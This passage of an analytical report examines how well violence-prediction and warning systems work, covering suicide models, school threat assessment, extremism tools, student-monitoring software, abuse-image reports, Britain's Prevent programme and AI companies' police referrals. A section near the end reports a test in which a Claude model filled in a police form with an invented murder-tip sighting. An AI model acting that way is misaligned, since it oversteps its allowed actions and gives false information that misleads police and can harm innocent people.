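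The conversion assumes that the tool distinguishes people equally well everywhere, which may be too pessimistic. In a prison, a criminal record does little to predict who will reoffend, because everyone has one. It is more informative in the general population, so the likelihood ratio might be higher there. The ratio would have to rise from 2 to about 25 to keep precision at 48% among the patients in the drug trial. Other differences would make the tool less accurate. Buchanan points out that past behaviour is the strongest predictor in these formulas, so they will miss most people's first act of violence. A chatbot company usually doesn't have a user's criminal record.

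### Suicide prediction as a check

Suicide researchers have tried to predict a rare event from very large sets of records, so their results show whether the arithmetic holds in practice. In 2019 Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed suicide prediction models from five countries. According to a summary in *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but most had a precision of 1% or less. Both are possible because suicide is so rare that overall accuracy mostly reflects the people who survive.

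Precision is higher where suicidal behaviour is more common. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* (2025) reports on a model that flagged the 5% of American veterans at highest risk after they left psychiatric hospitals. This group included 41% of the veterans who died by suicide in the first week, with a precision of 0.2%, and 45% of those who died by suicide within 180 days, with a precision of 1.6%. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* reports models that found two thirds of the patients who would attempt suicide within a month, with a precision of about 30%. That was a little more than twice the rate of attempts among all the patients in the study, so the precision was due in large part to the choice of patients.

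More complex models add little. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared a simple model of suicide attempts with a combination of several detailed ones. For the 1% of mental health visits with the highest scores, precision was 10.4% with the simple model and 11.1% with the combination.

Defenders of these models reply that low precision can be good enough. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) cites an estimate that a safety plan and follow-up phone calls would be worth their cost in American primary care even if only 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. This is a sound argument for offering help that someone can decline, but not for a police visit, which costs more and can frighten or endanger the person.

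### People convicted of threatening to kill

Studies of people who made threats give some idea of how much a flagged user's risk of violence differs from that of a random member of the public. In *Threats to kill*, Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2007) traced 613 people convicted of threatening to kill in the Australian state of Victoria in 1993 and 1994, and searched police records for the following ten years.

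In that time, 44% of the group were convicted of a violent offence. Nineteen people (3%) committed a homicide, and another eight attempted murder. The homicide rate was more than 100 times that expected by chance. Five of the homicide victims were people the offender had originally threatened. Sixteen members of the group killed themselves.

Many in the group had committed more serious crimes along with the threat, which could explain some of the later violence. Warren and colleagues therefore looked separately at 207 people who had avoided prison and whose threat was their main or only offence. The share with a later violent conviction fell to 33%, but 2.4% still committed a homicide.

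These results contradict the common belief that people who make threats rarely act on them. They also seem to conflict with the research that Silver and colleagues cite, in which direct threats did not correlate with later attacks. The reason may be whom people threaten. Warren and colleagues mention studies of threats to public figures, some of which found that a threat made violence less likely. In Victoria, about three quarters of the threats were against partners, relatives, acquaintances or colleagues, and almost none were against public figures. A man who threatens his former wife may be much more dangerous to her than someone who writes a politician an angry letter is to the politician.

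Even in this unusually dangerous group, 97% had no homicide on record after ten years. If the police had guarded every threatened person for a decade, they would have guarded more than 120 people for each one the threatener killed.

The rates for chatbot users are probably far lower. Surveys suggest that 1.5% to 2% of people receive a frightening threat each year, and only about 30% of them tell the police. The case then had to end in a conviction, which required that the victim had felt fear. Each step probably removed many less serious cases. A person who tells a chatbot "I'm going to kill him" has not frightened the intended victim, who may never learn of it.

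The way cases are selected can greatly affect the measured rate of violence. *No Idle Threat* (2019), a study of psychiatric patients, calls most violent threats harmless expressions of emotion, yet 55% of the threats in its Australian sample ended in violence. The researchers took the threats from incident reports, which staff are presumably more likely to write when a threat turns into an assault.

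### Students who made threats

Schools hold the largest body of follow-up data on threats. In 2001 the psychologist Dewey Cornell and his team at the University of Virginia began to develop guidelines for school staff who learn that a student has threatened someone. Under the guidelines, a group that includes a school administrator, a mental health professional and a police officer decides how serious the threat is. A threat is "transient" if it was a joke or an outburst that the student can explain or apologise for. Otherwise it is "substantive", and the school has to protect the potential victim. A substantive threat is serious if the student threatened to hit or fight somebody, and very serious if the student threatened to kill, rape or use a weapon.

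*School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, Cornell and colleagues, 2023) covers 23,135 assessments from one school year, about one for every 110 students. The schools recorded both the team's judgement and what happened next for 14,345 of them.

| Team's judgement | Cases | No attempt | Attempt stopped | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a threat | 2,957 | 96.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Transient | 8,667 | 91.7% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
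| Serious substantive | 2,026 | 65.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Very serious substantive | 695 | 66.0% | 21.4% | 12.5% |

If a substantive rating counts as a flag and any attempt counts as a correct prediction, the teams' precision was 34%. Their sensitivity was 54%, so almost half of the attempts came from students whose threats the teams had not considered serious. Their false-positive rate was 14%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. This is better than the results for the instruments in Fazel's review under their broad definition of a flag, but the teams could interview the students, which no chatbot company can do.

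However, the 34% figure depends on a very broad definition of violence. A student who had threatened to shoot a classmate and later shoved him would count as having carried out the threat. The schools recorded a broken bone or a hospital stay in only four of the 695 very serious cases (0.6%). The true number may be somewhat higher, since the schools gave no information on injuries for about 40% of the attacks.

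Few students were seriously hurt in other studies of Cornell's guidelines, but the studies differ on how often students acted on threats. Cornell's first field test found that no student had carried out a threat. Burnette, Datta and Cornell, in *The Distinction Between Transient and Substantive Student Threats*, found attempts in 2.5% of 844 Virginia cases. Kerere and Cornell report attempts in 17% of a later sample of 621 cases, with three serious injuries. *Violence Following Threat Assessment* (2026) found attempts in 10% of 2,349 cases from 166 schools in five states, with seven serious injuries.

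Differences in record-keeping probably explain much of this range. In Florida, 21 of the 52 districts that supplied outcomes reported no carried-out threats, while one district supplied 44% of the transient threats that students carried out. Maeng and colleagues suspect that some schools counted fights from before the assessment as carried-out threats, which would mean the teams were describing the past in those cases. Cornell discloses a financial interest in training schools to use the guidelines.

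The ranking seems reliable, since substantive threats led to attempts far more often in every study that compared the two kinds of threat. But a low rating doesn't rule out violence. In 2013 a Colorado student whom a school team had assessed as a "low-level risk" killed another student and himself. According to Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, the team had not considered all the available information and followed up too little.

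### Tools for extremist violence

Police and prison services have their own instruments for assessing people who might commit a terrorist attack. The violence they assess is the closest to the planned attacks that chatbot companies worry about, but these instruments have the weakest evidence.

The TRAP-18 lists 18 signs, eight of which are supposed to appear shortly before an attack. Those eight include preparing for an attack, identifying with earlier attackers, a burst of activity, and a belief that violence is the only option left. The VERA-2R is a similar guide for professionals who assess terrorist suspects and offenders. The German police use a scoring tool called RADAR-iTE to decide which known Islamists to watch most closely.

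In *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) looked for every study up to the end of 2021 that had tested such a tool with data. They found 20, covering six tools and 1,106 people. Thirteen concerned the TRAP-18, and three of those examined one attacker each. None of the 20 assessed people first and then followed them to see what they did, so none showed a tool correctly predicting an attack.

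Instead, researchers scored people whose actions were already known, mostly from news reports and other public sources. The TRAP-18 separated attackers from others fairly well in these studies, with a pooled correlation of 0.62, but the results varied widely. Knowledge of the outcome could have influenced the scoring, and reporters investigate the lives of people who have killed much more thoroughly. One of the larger studies compared attackers with people whose attacks the authorities had stopped. Both groups had meant to attack, so the comparison cannot show whether the tool would recognise someone harmless.

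There is even less evidence for the other two tools. The review's only study of the VERA, an earlier version of the VERA-2R, used five cases. Duits and Kempes (2023), in *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, later tested whether assessors agreed with one another about roughly 30 convicted Dutch terrorists. The assessors mostly agreed, but that doesn't show that their assessments were correct. RADAR-iTE is not among the six tools for which the review found a usable study, although police forces may hold unpublished evaluations. Clesle et al. (2024), whose own review includes RADAR-iTE, also found that data on prediction were seldom available.

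Assessors may also agree less outside research. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two experienced researchers scored 0.93 with the ERG22+, a tool from the prison service of England and Wales. Trained practitioners who assessed two cases with it scored 0.47 and 0.59.

Some researchers are more hopeful. *Seeing Through Troubled Water* (2025) argues that tools based on behaviour, including the TRAP-18, seem able to identify people who are planning terrorist violence, though it also calls for more validation. Testing such a tool properly would be difficult. Suppose the police assessed 1,000 suspects, five of whom later carried out an attack, and the tool had flagged four of the five. The measured sensitivity would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from about 28% to over 99%. Several countries would have to pool their cases for years to narrow that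 range much.

### When prevention makes a correct prediction look false

People whom an assessor considers dangerous often receive treatment, supervision or a visit from the police. If this keeps them from becoming violent, a follow-up study counts them as false positives.

Suppose a school team rates 100 students as dangerous, 40 of whom would attack someone if left alone. Counselling and supervision prevent half of these attacks. The records show 20 attacks, so the team's precision appears to be 20% when it was really 40%. But the records would be the same if only 20 of the students had been dangerous and the interventions had prevented no attacks.

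The Florida schools reduce this problem by recording attempts that somebody stopped. Without those cases, the precision of a substantive rating would fall from 34% to 17%. The schools stopped 63% of the attempts after very serious threats and 46% after serious ones, perhaps because staff watched the first group more closely. It may also be easier to stop a student who is fetching a weapon than one who throws a punch. Neither figure includes students who gave up the idea after talking to a counsellor, because they never made an attempt.

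Fazel and colleagues looked for signs of this effect in the clinical research. They reasoned that staff would be more likely to act on a rating made at the time than on one that researchers later reconstructed from old files. If intervention hid many correct predictions, studies using ratings made at the time should find lower accuracy. Fazel and colleagues found no difference, but the comparison was indirect, and they called for clinical trials to resolve the question.

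Hidden successes can reasonably explain why a precision that should have been 40% was measured at 20%, but not why a search for rare attackers has very low precision. In the example of a billion chatbot users, the automated system flagged about a million people, 900 of whom attacked. Half of those flags could have been correct only if interventions had prevented 99.8% of about 500,000 planned attacks. Researchers often test the suicide models on old records, where no clinician had acted on the model's score, and precision was low there too, although some of those patients were in treatment for other reasons.

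### Managing a case instead of predicting it

Many threat assessors would say that these accuracy figures don't measure what their work is meant to do. *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, 2024) describes threat assessment as combining assessment, intervention and management, with the aim of resolving conflicts before they escalate. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (2026), a case study that uses the TRAP-18, presents that tool as a way to prioritise cases and manage risk. On this view, a team needs to find out what is wrong and deal with it, which it can do without knowing whether a student will attack.

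This argument has considerable merit. Two students in a feud may need mediation even if neither would have become violent, so a team that arranges it has not made an error if no fight follows. Assessors can also change their minds as they learn more, while the studies usually score a single rating.

But a team with limited time still needs prediction to choose which cases to manage closely, and that choice is useful only if it picks out the more dangerous people. The school data support the claim that teams can do this, but almost no comparable data exist for terrorism.

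The reply also depends on evidence that managed cases end in less violence than similar cases without management. A low number of injuries is not enough, because Florida's 33 known serious injuries in more than 14,000 cases might be a success or might be roughly what would have happened without any assessment. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove prevention, and say they could not set up a comparison group because Florida requires every school to assess threats. In psychiatry, where controlled trials are possible, the developers of OxMIV cite trial evidence that structured judgement instruments do not improve patients' outcomes. Researchers could still learn something in schools by randomly assigning borderline cases to more or less follow-up, without leaving any serious threat unattended.

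A chatbot company can use this defence only if someone then manages the case. A school team can speak to the student again the next week, ring the parents and notice if things get worse. OpenAI gave up its means of watching the Tumbler Ridge attacker when it banned her account in June 2025, at least until she opened a second account, which it failed to detect. A referral would have passed the case to the police, who might have managed it for months or closed it after one visit.

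## Records of earlier warning systems: schools, platforms and tip lines

For years, schools, social media platforms and police forces have handled far more alerts about dangerous people than any follow-up study has covered. Software or worried people flag a small share of a population, and a reviewer then decides which alerts deserve attention. These organizations' records often include the share of alerts that a reviewer judged well founded. That share is rarely precision in the strict sense, because hardly anyone checks what the flagged people went on to do.

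### Software that reads pupils' accounts

Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. The software alerts school staff, and sometimes the police. The companies do not publish their false alarm rates, so outsiders can learn them only from districts that keep their own count.

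*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, analysed data that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, released under a public records request. In ten months, the Gaggle software alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. The district later changed the software's settings to reduce false alarms.

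A precision of slightly over a third would be remarkably good for predicting violence, but an alert counted as correct if an official saw any issue worth dealing with. Gaggle also looks for nudity, for example, and it wrongly flagged pictures by students in a photography class. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If that means 50, all within the ten months, it would be about 4% of the alerts. Officials considered those threats imminent, but they couldn't know what the students would have done. The data also don't cover students in danger whom Gaggle missed, so nobody can calculate its sensitivity.

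The school safety program in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, and these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluation. That rate, about 14%, measures how often the authorities took drastic action, so a mistaken alert would count as a success if it alarmed an officer enough to act.

*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a news investigation reposted by Value the Markets, reports that Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, in a year, about 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school it flagged about one in four. With flags this common, a flag can multiply the odds that a student is dangerous by at most about 10 in the district and 4 at the arts school. Art students probably write more stories with violent scenes, as one of those flagged had done, but there is no reason to think they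 are more dangerous.

A counsellor in the district defended the alerts because they let her meet students she had not met before. This defence is reasonable only if the alerts lead to friendly conversations rather than police visits.

### Platforms' reports of abuse images

American law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC tries to work out where the reported user is and passes the report to the police there. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, nearly all from platforms.

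For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people who work with these reports, including police officers, prosecutors and platform employees. NCMEC considered only 49% of the 2022 reports actionable, but the rest were not necessarily mistakes. Some lacked the information police would need to investigate, and others concerned viral images, which people sometimes share as tasteless memes or out of outrage. A report can therefore be legally correct and still not help police find an abuser.

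Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest in the United States range from 5% to 7.6%. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the 2022 reports in his state led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child who was being blackmailed with sexual images. Nobody knows what these figures would be if the police investigated every report fully, but many interviewees suspected they would be higher.

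In Germany, staff of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) review the reports that NCMEC sends. BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a government press release, gives a total of 205,728 reports for 2024, of which 106,353, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law. heise online's *Sexual abuse* says the BKA passed about 16,000 cases to state authorities. The number of cases is about 8% of the number of reports, but the share of reports that proved useful may be higher because a single case can involve many reports.

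The share of Irish reports that count as false alarms depends heavily on the definition. ICCL's *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, found that police had verified that 471 of NCMEC's 2020 reports, just over 11%, did not contain abuse material. Some showed children playing on a beach. EDRi, a European digital rights network that campaigns against scanning for such material, says that in the same data only 20% of reports contained abuse material and fewer than 10% were actionable. Roughly 69% were therefore neither confirmed as abuse material nor verified as free of it. A supporter of scanning could count only the 11% as false alarms, while an opponent could count all 80% that were not confirmed as abuse material.

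AI companies now send reports in large numbers too. OpenAI made 75,027 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day in the later period, according to its *Trust & transparency* page and an earlier report. In the first half of 2026 it received only 794 government requests for user data. The number of users behind the reports is unknown, because OpenAI may send several about the same person or image. The figures show that a chatbot company can send an outside body hundreds of reports a day about its users, at least where the law requires it and a clearinghouse exists to receive the reports.

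### Facebook's search for suicidal posts

In 2017 Facebook introduced software that looks for posts and live videos by people who may be about to kill themselves. Trained staff review what it flags. They can send the person helpline details or, in urgent cases, ask local emergency services to check on them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in the past year. He did not say how many of them had been in danger when help arrived, or how many flags reviewers had dismissed. The figure therefore shows the system's scale but not its precision. Precision would also be hard to check later, because a successful rescue looks the same as a false alarm.

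### People who report people: Britain's Prevent programme

Prevent is a British government programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. It relies mostly on reports, called referrals, from people who have met the person concerned, such as teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), specialist police officers assess each referral, and if they see a risk of radicalisation they can send it to a local panel called Channel, which may include police, health, education and social services. The panel can offer support such as mentoring, which the person is free to refuse.

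In the year to March 2025, Prevent received 8,778 reports from England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025). Schools and other education bodies made 36% of them and the police 30%. Of all the reports, panels discussed 20% and adopted 17% as cases.

The year before, panels had adopted only 7%. Most of the increase came because the Home Office now counts a case as adopted when the panel decides to adopt it, rather than when the person consents to support. At least 767 people consented in the year to March 2025, about 9% of reports, which matches the average for earlier years. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) gives similar proportions since 2015. Of more than 66,000 reports, panels considered about 19%, and about 9% led to someone accepting support.

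Reports have kept rising, reaching 10,293 in the year to September 2025, up 39% on the year before (Rennolds, 2026, *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*). According to ASIS International's *Prevent program referrals*, panels adopted 1,810 cases in that period, and 56% of those people consented to support. About 10% of reports therefore led to someone accepting support.

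Panels adopt people who seem susceptible to radicalisation, and sometimes adopt a case just to find out whether the person is, so adoption does not mean that the panel expected an attack. A report can also be rejected without being baseless. Police sent 4,363 reports to other services, such as schools and health care, and reports needing "no further action" included some about people already receiving support and some about people too dangerous for a voluntary programme.

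The reports most like a chatbot company's flags concern people who are fascinated by extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks and have no other ideology. Panels adopted 126 of these 469 cases, or 27%. They adopted only 4% of cases in which the police identified no ideology or other susceptibility. Specific worries seem more likely to be warranted than vague ones, although panels may also have been more willing to adopt cases that reminded them of a recent attack.

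That attack took place in Southport in July 2024, when Axel Rudakubana killed three girls at a children's dance class. People had reported him to Prevent three times. The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025), commissioned after the attack, found that staff had enough evidence to escalate his case but closed it too early, according to Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels*. The reviewers knew what he had done, so hindsight may have influenced them. But his case shows that a closed report is not necessarily a false alarm. Channel checks on people six and twelve months after they leave, but the annual statistics do not include later outcomes for the nearly 7,000 reports that ended before a panel discussion.

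After the attack, the number of reports rose sharply, and the share that panels discussed rose from 17% to 21%. If frightened teachers had mostly sent in weaker cases, that share should have fallen. Perhaps the new reports were better, or perhaps the police lowered their standard for passing a case on. The second explanation has some support. *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that panels were discussing more borderline cases. New assessment tools may also have contributed.

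The National Audit Office found evidence that Prevent helps the people who accept support, but said it was "inherently difficult to prove" that the programme reduces terrorism. *National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective* (2026), by the campaign group Prevent Watch, makes a stronger claim in its title than the auditors did.

### Comparing the records

| Type of alert | Who reviews it | What counts as correct | Share confirmed |
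|---|---|---|---|
| Gaggle alert, Lawrence | School officials | Officials see a real issue | Just over a third |
| Gaggle alert, Polk County | School safety staff and other authorities | Involuntary hospitalisation | About 14% |
| Platform report of abuse images, 2022 | NCMEC | Enough information, and not a viral image | 49% |
| The same kind of report, United States | Police | Arrest | 5% to 7.6% |
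| The same kind of report, Germany, 2024 | BKA staff | Relevant under German criminal law | 52% |
| The same kind of report, Ireland, 2020 | Irish police | Contains abuse material | 20% |
| Report to Prevent, 2024–25 | Police, then a local panel | Panel adopts the case | 17% |
| Report to Prevent, 2024–25 | Police, then a local panel | Person also accepts support | About 9% |
| Facebook's suicide flag | Facebook's reviewers, then emergency services | No published measure | Unknown |

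The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because a stricter definition of a correct alert lowers the percentage even when the alerts are the same. None of them measures the share of flagged people who would have seriously hurt someone. For planned violence, that share is almost certainly much smaller.

### Checking an image and checking a threat

An illegal image already exists when the alert arrives, so a reviewer can compare it with the legal definition and a second reviewer can repeat the check. Platforms can then store a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of each confirmed image and use it to recognise copies, which makes later alerts more reliable.

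A novelist and a future attacker can write the same violent sentence, so a reviewer cannot tell from the words alone whether an alert about an attack was correct. To find out, the reviewer would have to wait, perhaps for months, and do nothing that might change the outcome. No responsible company would do that with a user it thought dangerous, so it gets little feedback on its mistakes, apart from the rare attack that everyone hears about.

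Even images can be hard to check. Reviewers often cannot tell whether a picture shows an older teenager or a young adult. Since a 2016 American court ruling, NCMEC has also not opened files bound for American police unless the platform says that it viewed them first. Many police officers believe they need a warrant to open such files, and some have obtained one and found that the file was a meme.

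Confirming the image also doesn't establish whether the person who uploaded it is abusing a child. Grossman and colleagues describe pairs of nearly identical reports, each about one person uploading one image. In each pair, one investigation leads nowhere and the other uncovers ongoing abuse, and the police could not have known from the reports which to investigate first. Reviewers of violent chats have much the same problem. But police can often establish whether abuse is happening now by searching a suspect's home and devices. If they search the home of someone who might attack a school in eight months and find no weapon or plan, that person could still form a plan later.

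### What people who know the person can add

In Tennessee, an offensive joke by a 13-year-old set off her school's monitoring software. Her mother says the context showed it was no threat. The friends she was chatting with had seen the teasing that led up to it and knew how she normally talked.

A friend, parent or teacher may also know that someone has recently changed, has access to a gun or has just lost a job. Such independent information makes a second check useful. Facebook's designers used some of it by having the software treat friends' comments, such as "Are you ok?", as a sign that a post was serious. Police officers who handle CyberTipline reports look for names they recognise. Grossman and colleagues found that these officers want platform employees to pass on their hunches, although the employees disagree about whether they should.

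Human reports can also be much more selective. Prevent receives about 142 a year per million people, so about one person in 7,000 is reported. The highest possible likelihood ratio is therefore about 7,000, compared with 10 for the school alerts in Vancouver. If, to use an invented figure, one future terrorist in ten were reported in a given year, the ratio would be about 700. Part of the gap exists because Prevent covers everyone, including many elderly people whom nobody would suspect. Still, software that flags a tenth of a population cannot achieve a ratio above 10, even if it detects every attacker.

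People also report too much. An independent commission found that the legal duty on British schools and colleges to report concerns had led to over-reporting, according to FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges, review finds*. England's Children's Commissioner found that 79% of the 4,715 reports about children in 2024–25 were closed without going further in the Prevent programme. Reports from people may also be second-hand. In Lawrence, police dealt mostly with spoken threats that someone had allegedly overheard, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district, law enforcement work to manage surge in gun threats* (2024). Police investigated each threat, and by early October at least two cases had gone to the district attorney for possible charges.

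The greater weakness of human reports is that witnesses may not come forward. The FBI's files on 63 shooters contained no example of anyone reporting leakage. Software can detect a threat without a witness. At a Florida school, Lightspeed Alert picked up something threatening that two students had typed about a teacher and then deleted. A school can combine the two kinds of evidence by asking a teacher about a student the software flagged, but a chatbot company usually has nobody to ask about a user.

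### What the volume of alerts does to the police

One American detective may be responsible for 2,000 CyberTipline reports a year. That leaves about an hour of working time for each, while a full investigation can take months. Officers therefore have to choose which reports to pursue, and one person told Grossman and colleagues that they "hold their finger up in the air to feel the wind". They can choose badly, because some of the lowest-priority reports have led to major cases. A report about a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse.

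Platforms have little reason to limit their reports. Software can detect an image, report it and suspend the account in milliseconds, failing to report could break the law, and most of the burden of handling reports falls on the police. An employee at one platform said the company thought it best to over-report.

Extra reports can even reduce the number of offenders the police catch. As an invented example, suppose officers can investigate 100 reports a year and cannot tell good ones from bad. If they receive 200 reports, 20 of which concern abusers, they will find about 10 abusers. If the platform then lowers its threshold and sends 800 more reports, 10 of which concern abusers, the officers will find only about three of the 30, although the platform could truthfully say it had detected 50% more abusers. Better triage would reduce this effect.

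Delay does further damage. A former officer told Grossman and colleagues that by the time the police reached a report, the platform had often deleted the account data. Some platforms at the time kept the data for only the 90 days the law required.

German police face similar pressure. NCMEC's reports to them rose from 55,635 in 2020 to 205,728 in 2024, according to a BKA infographic, and heise online describes BKA officers as overwhelmed. Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the police were still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month in June 2026, after the European law that allowed voluntary scanning had lapsed.

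Too many alerts can also make reviewers less accurate. The National Audit Office warned that rising workloads and borderline cases increase the risk that Prevent panels in different areas will decide similar cases differently. Gaggle produced nearly 190 alerts within weeks of its introduction in the Lawrence school district, many outside school hours, and untrained staff could not cope, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has inundated district*.

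Platforms could prevent some of this waste by filling in the CyberTipline form properly. It has one box for suspected memes and another to confirm that an employee viewed the file. Ticking either can save an officer from seeking a pointless warrant, but many platforms leave them blank. NCMEC is reluctant to tell platforms in writing which fields matter most, because defence lawyers could then argue that the platforms were searching users' files on the government's behalf.

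## AI companies' referrals and the precision they could reach

OpenAI reports abuse images about 700 times a day but possible violence only about twice a day. On 30 October 2026, the company disclosed making more than 200 referrals between July and September, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). No newer count seems to have appeared by early December.

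OpenAI did not disclose how many users its system had flagged, how many referrals led to an arrest or how many were mistaken. It gave no figure for earlier quarters, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals rose after the Tumbler Ridge attack. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and updates every six months after that. The report is due to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not specified which data.

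In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data. At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI would make about 400 referrals in six months, 14 times as many. If that pace is typical, OpenAI contacts the police about a possible danger far more often than they contact it in an emergency, so it matters a great deal how well OpenAI chooses which cases to refer.

### Four referrals with different endings

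The best-documented referral concerns a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who began writing to ChatGPT about his girlfriend after she left him in March 2026. He soon threatened rape, murder and suicide, and wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on USA Today's reporting. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office in May.

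Detectives then found evidence that OpenAI did not have. The woman had saved screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her from a series of temporary phone numbers. Detectives saw the same pattern in the chats and judged the threat credible, according to 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). They arrested him about six days after receiving the chats. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, under a deal that gave him eight years' probation, no prison and no felony conviction on his record. He had told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer said he owned no guns, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

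Another Florida case involves Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. A woman allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. According to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026), Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a felony. The sheriff says she admitted using Claude like a "diary". This account comes from an arrest report, and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not confirmed it.

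In August 2026 Anthropic also reported a user to the San Francisco police. He had allegedly claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and to have Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera article. Most companies would report a user who named a target and claimed to own a rifle, though a company may be quicker to report threats against its own people.

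The fourth case comes from the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accuse a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Küstür's *ChatGPT mesajları sonrası OpenAI FBI’ı devreye soktu* (2026) also reports the arrest and OpenAI's role. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer.

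None of these outcomes shows what the person would have done. The Florida woman is charged with writing a threat, so a conviction would not prove she would have gone to the sheriff's office with a gun. The San Francisco man's release does not prove he was joking. The analyst was already harassing his former girlfriend, which was a good reason to intervene whether or not he would have killed her.

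In both of OpenAI's cases, investigators apparently received only the user's messages. A Florida officer noted that the file contained no replies from ChatGPT, and the Brazilian man's lawyer complains of the same omission. Without the replies, an assessor could misread a message such as "I wait by her car until she comes out", which might be a man's plan or his answer to a chatbot that had asked what his character does next. OpenAI's reviewers can read both sides of the conversation, so police may be checking the company's judgement with less information than its reviewers had.

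OpenAI says its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports as support. One is about the Brazilian farmer and the other is about a Florida stalking case, apparently the analyst's case. OpenAI presumably picked strong examples from those already public. Both men are said to have threatened someone close to them, and neither case is clearly a planned mass attack.

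### A false tip that no human reviewed

Anthropic has also sent the police a tip by accident. On 18 July 2026, one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted invented information about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. During an automated test, the model was making up example tasks on random web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

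The model wrote in the tip that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description of a suspect. The police department said the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026). Anthropic told the police in October and stopped the test. The department criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

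This tip is evidence about what could happen if a company let its models contact the police directly. It should not count as an error of Anthropic's referral process, because it involved no user, flag or reviewer and so was not a referral. A reviewer who asked where the information came from would have stopped it at once. The spam filter did stop it, but the tip was vague, and a more detailed false tip might have got through.

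### How well language models recognise violent intent

A detector has to separate people who intend violence from novelists, angry people and researchers who use the same words. Fazl Barez, who studies AI safety at the University of Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" distinguish a purely hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, although most measure something slightly different.

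Role-play causes many errors. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma tested 20 language models on 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit (*AICompanionBench*, 2026). Each model wrongly labelled between 3% and 90% of the 465 harmless conversations as harmful. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.4, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one harmless conversation, the user and the chatbot acted out a scene in which a man drags the user away as a sacrifice, and some models classified it as physical aggression.

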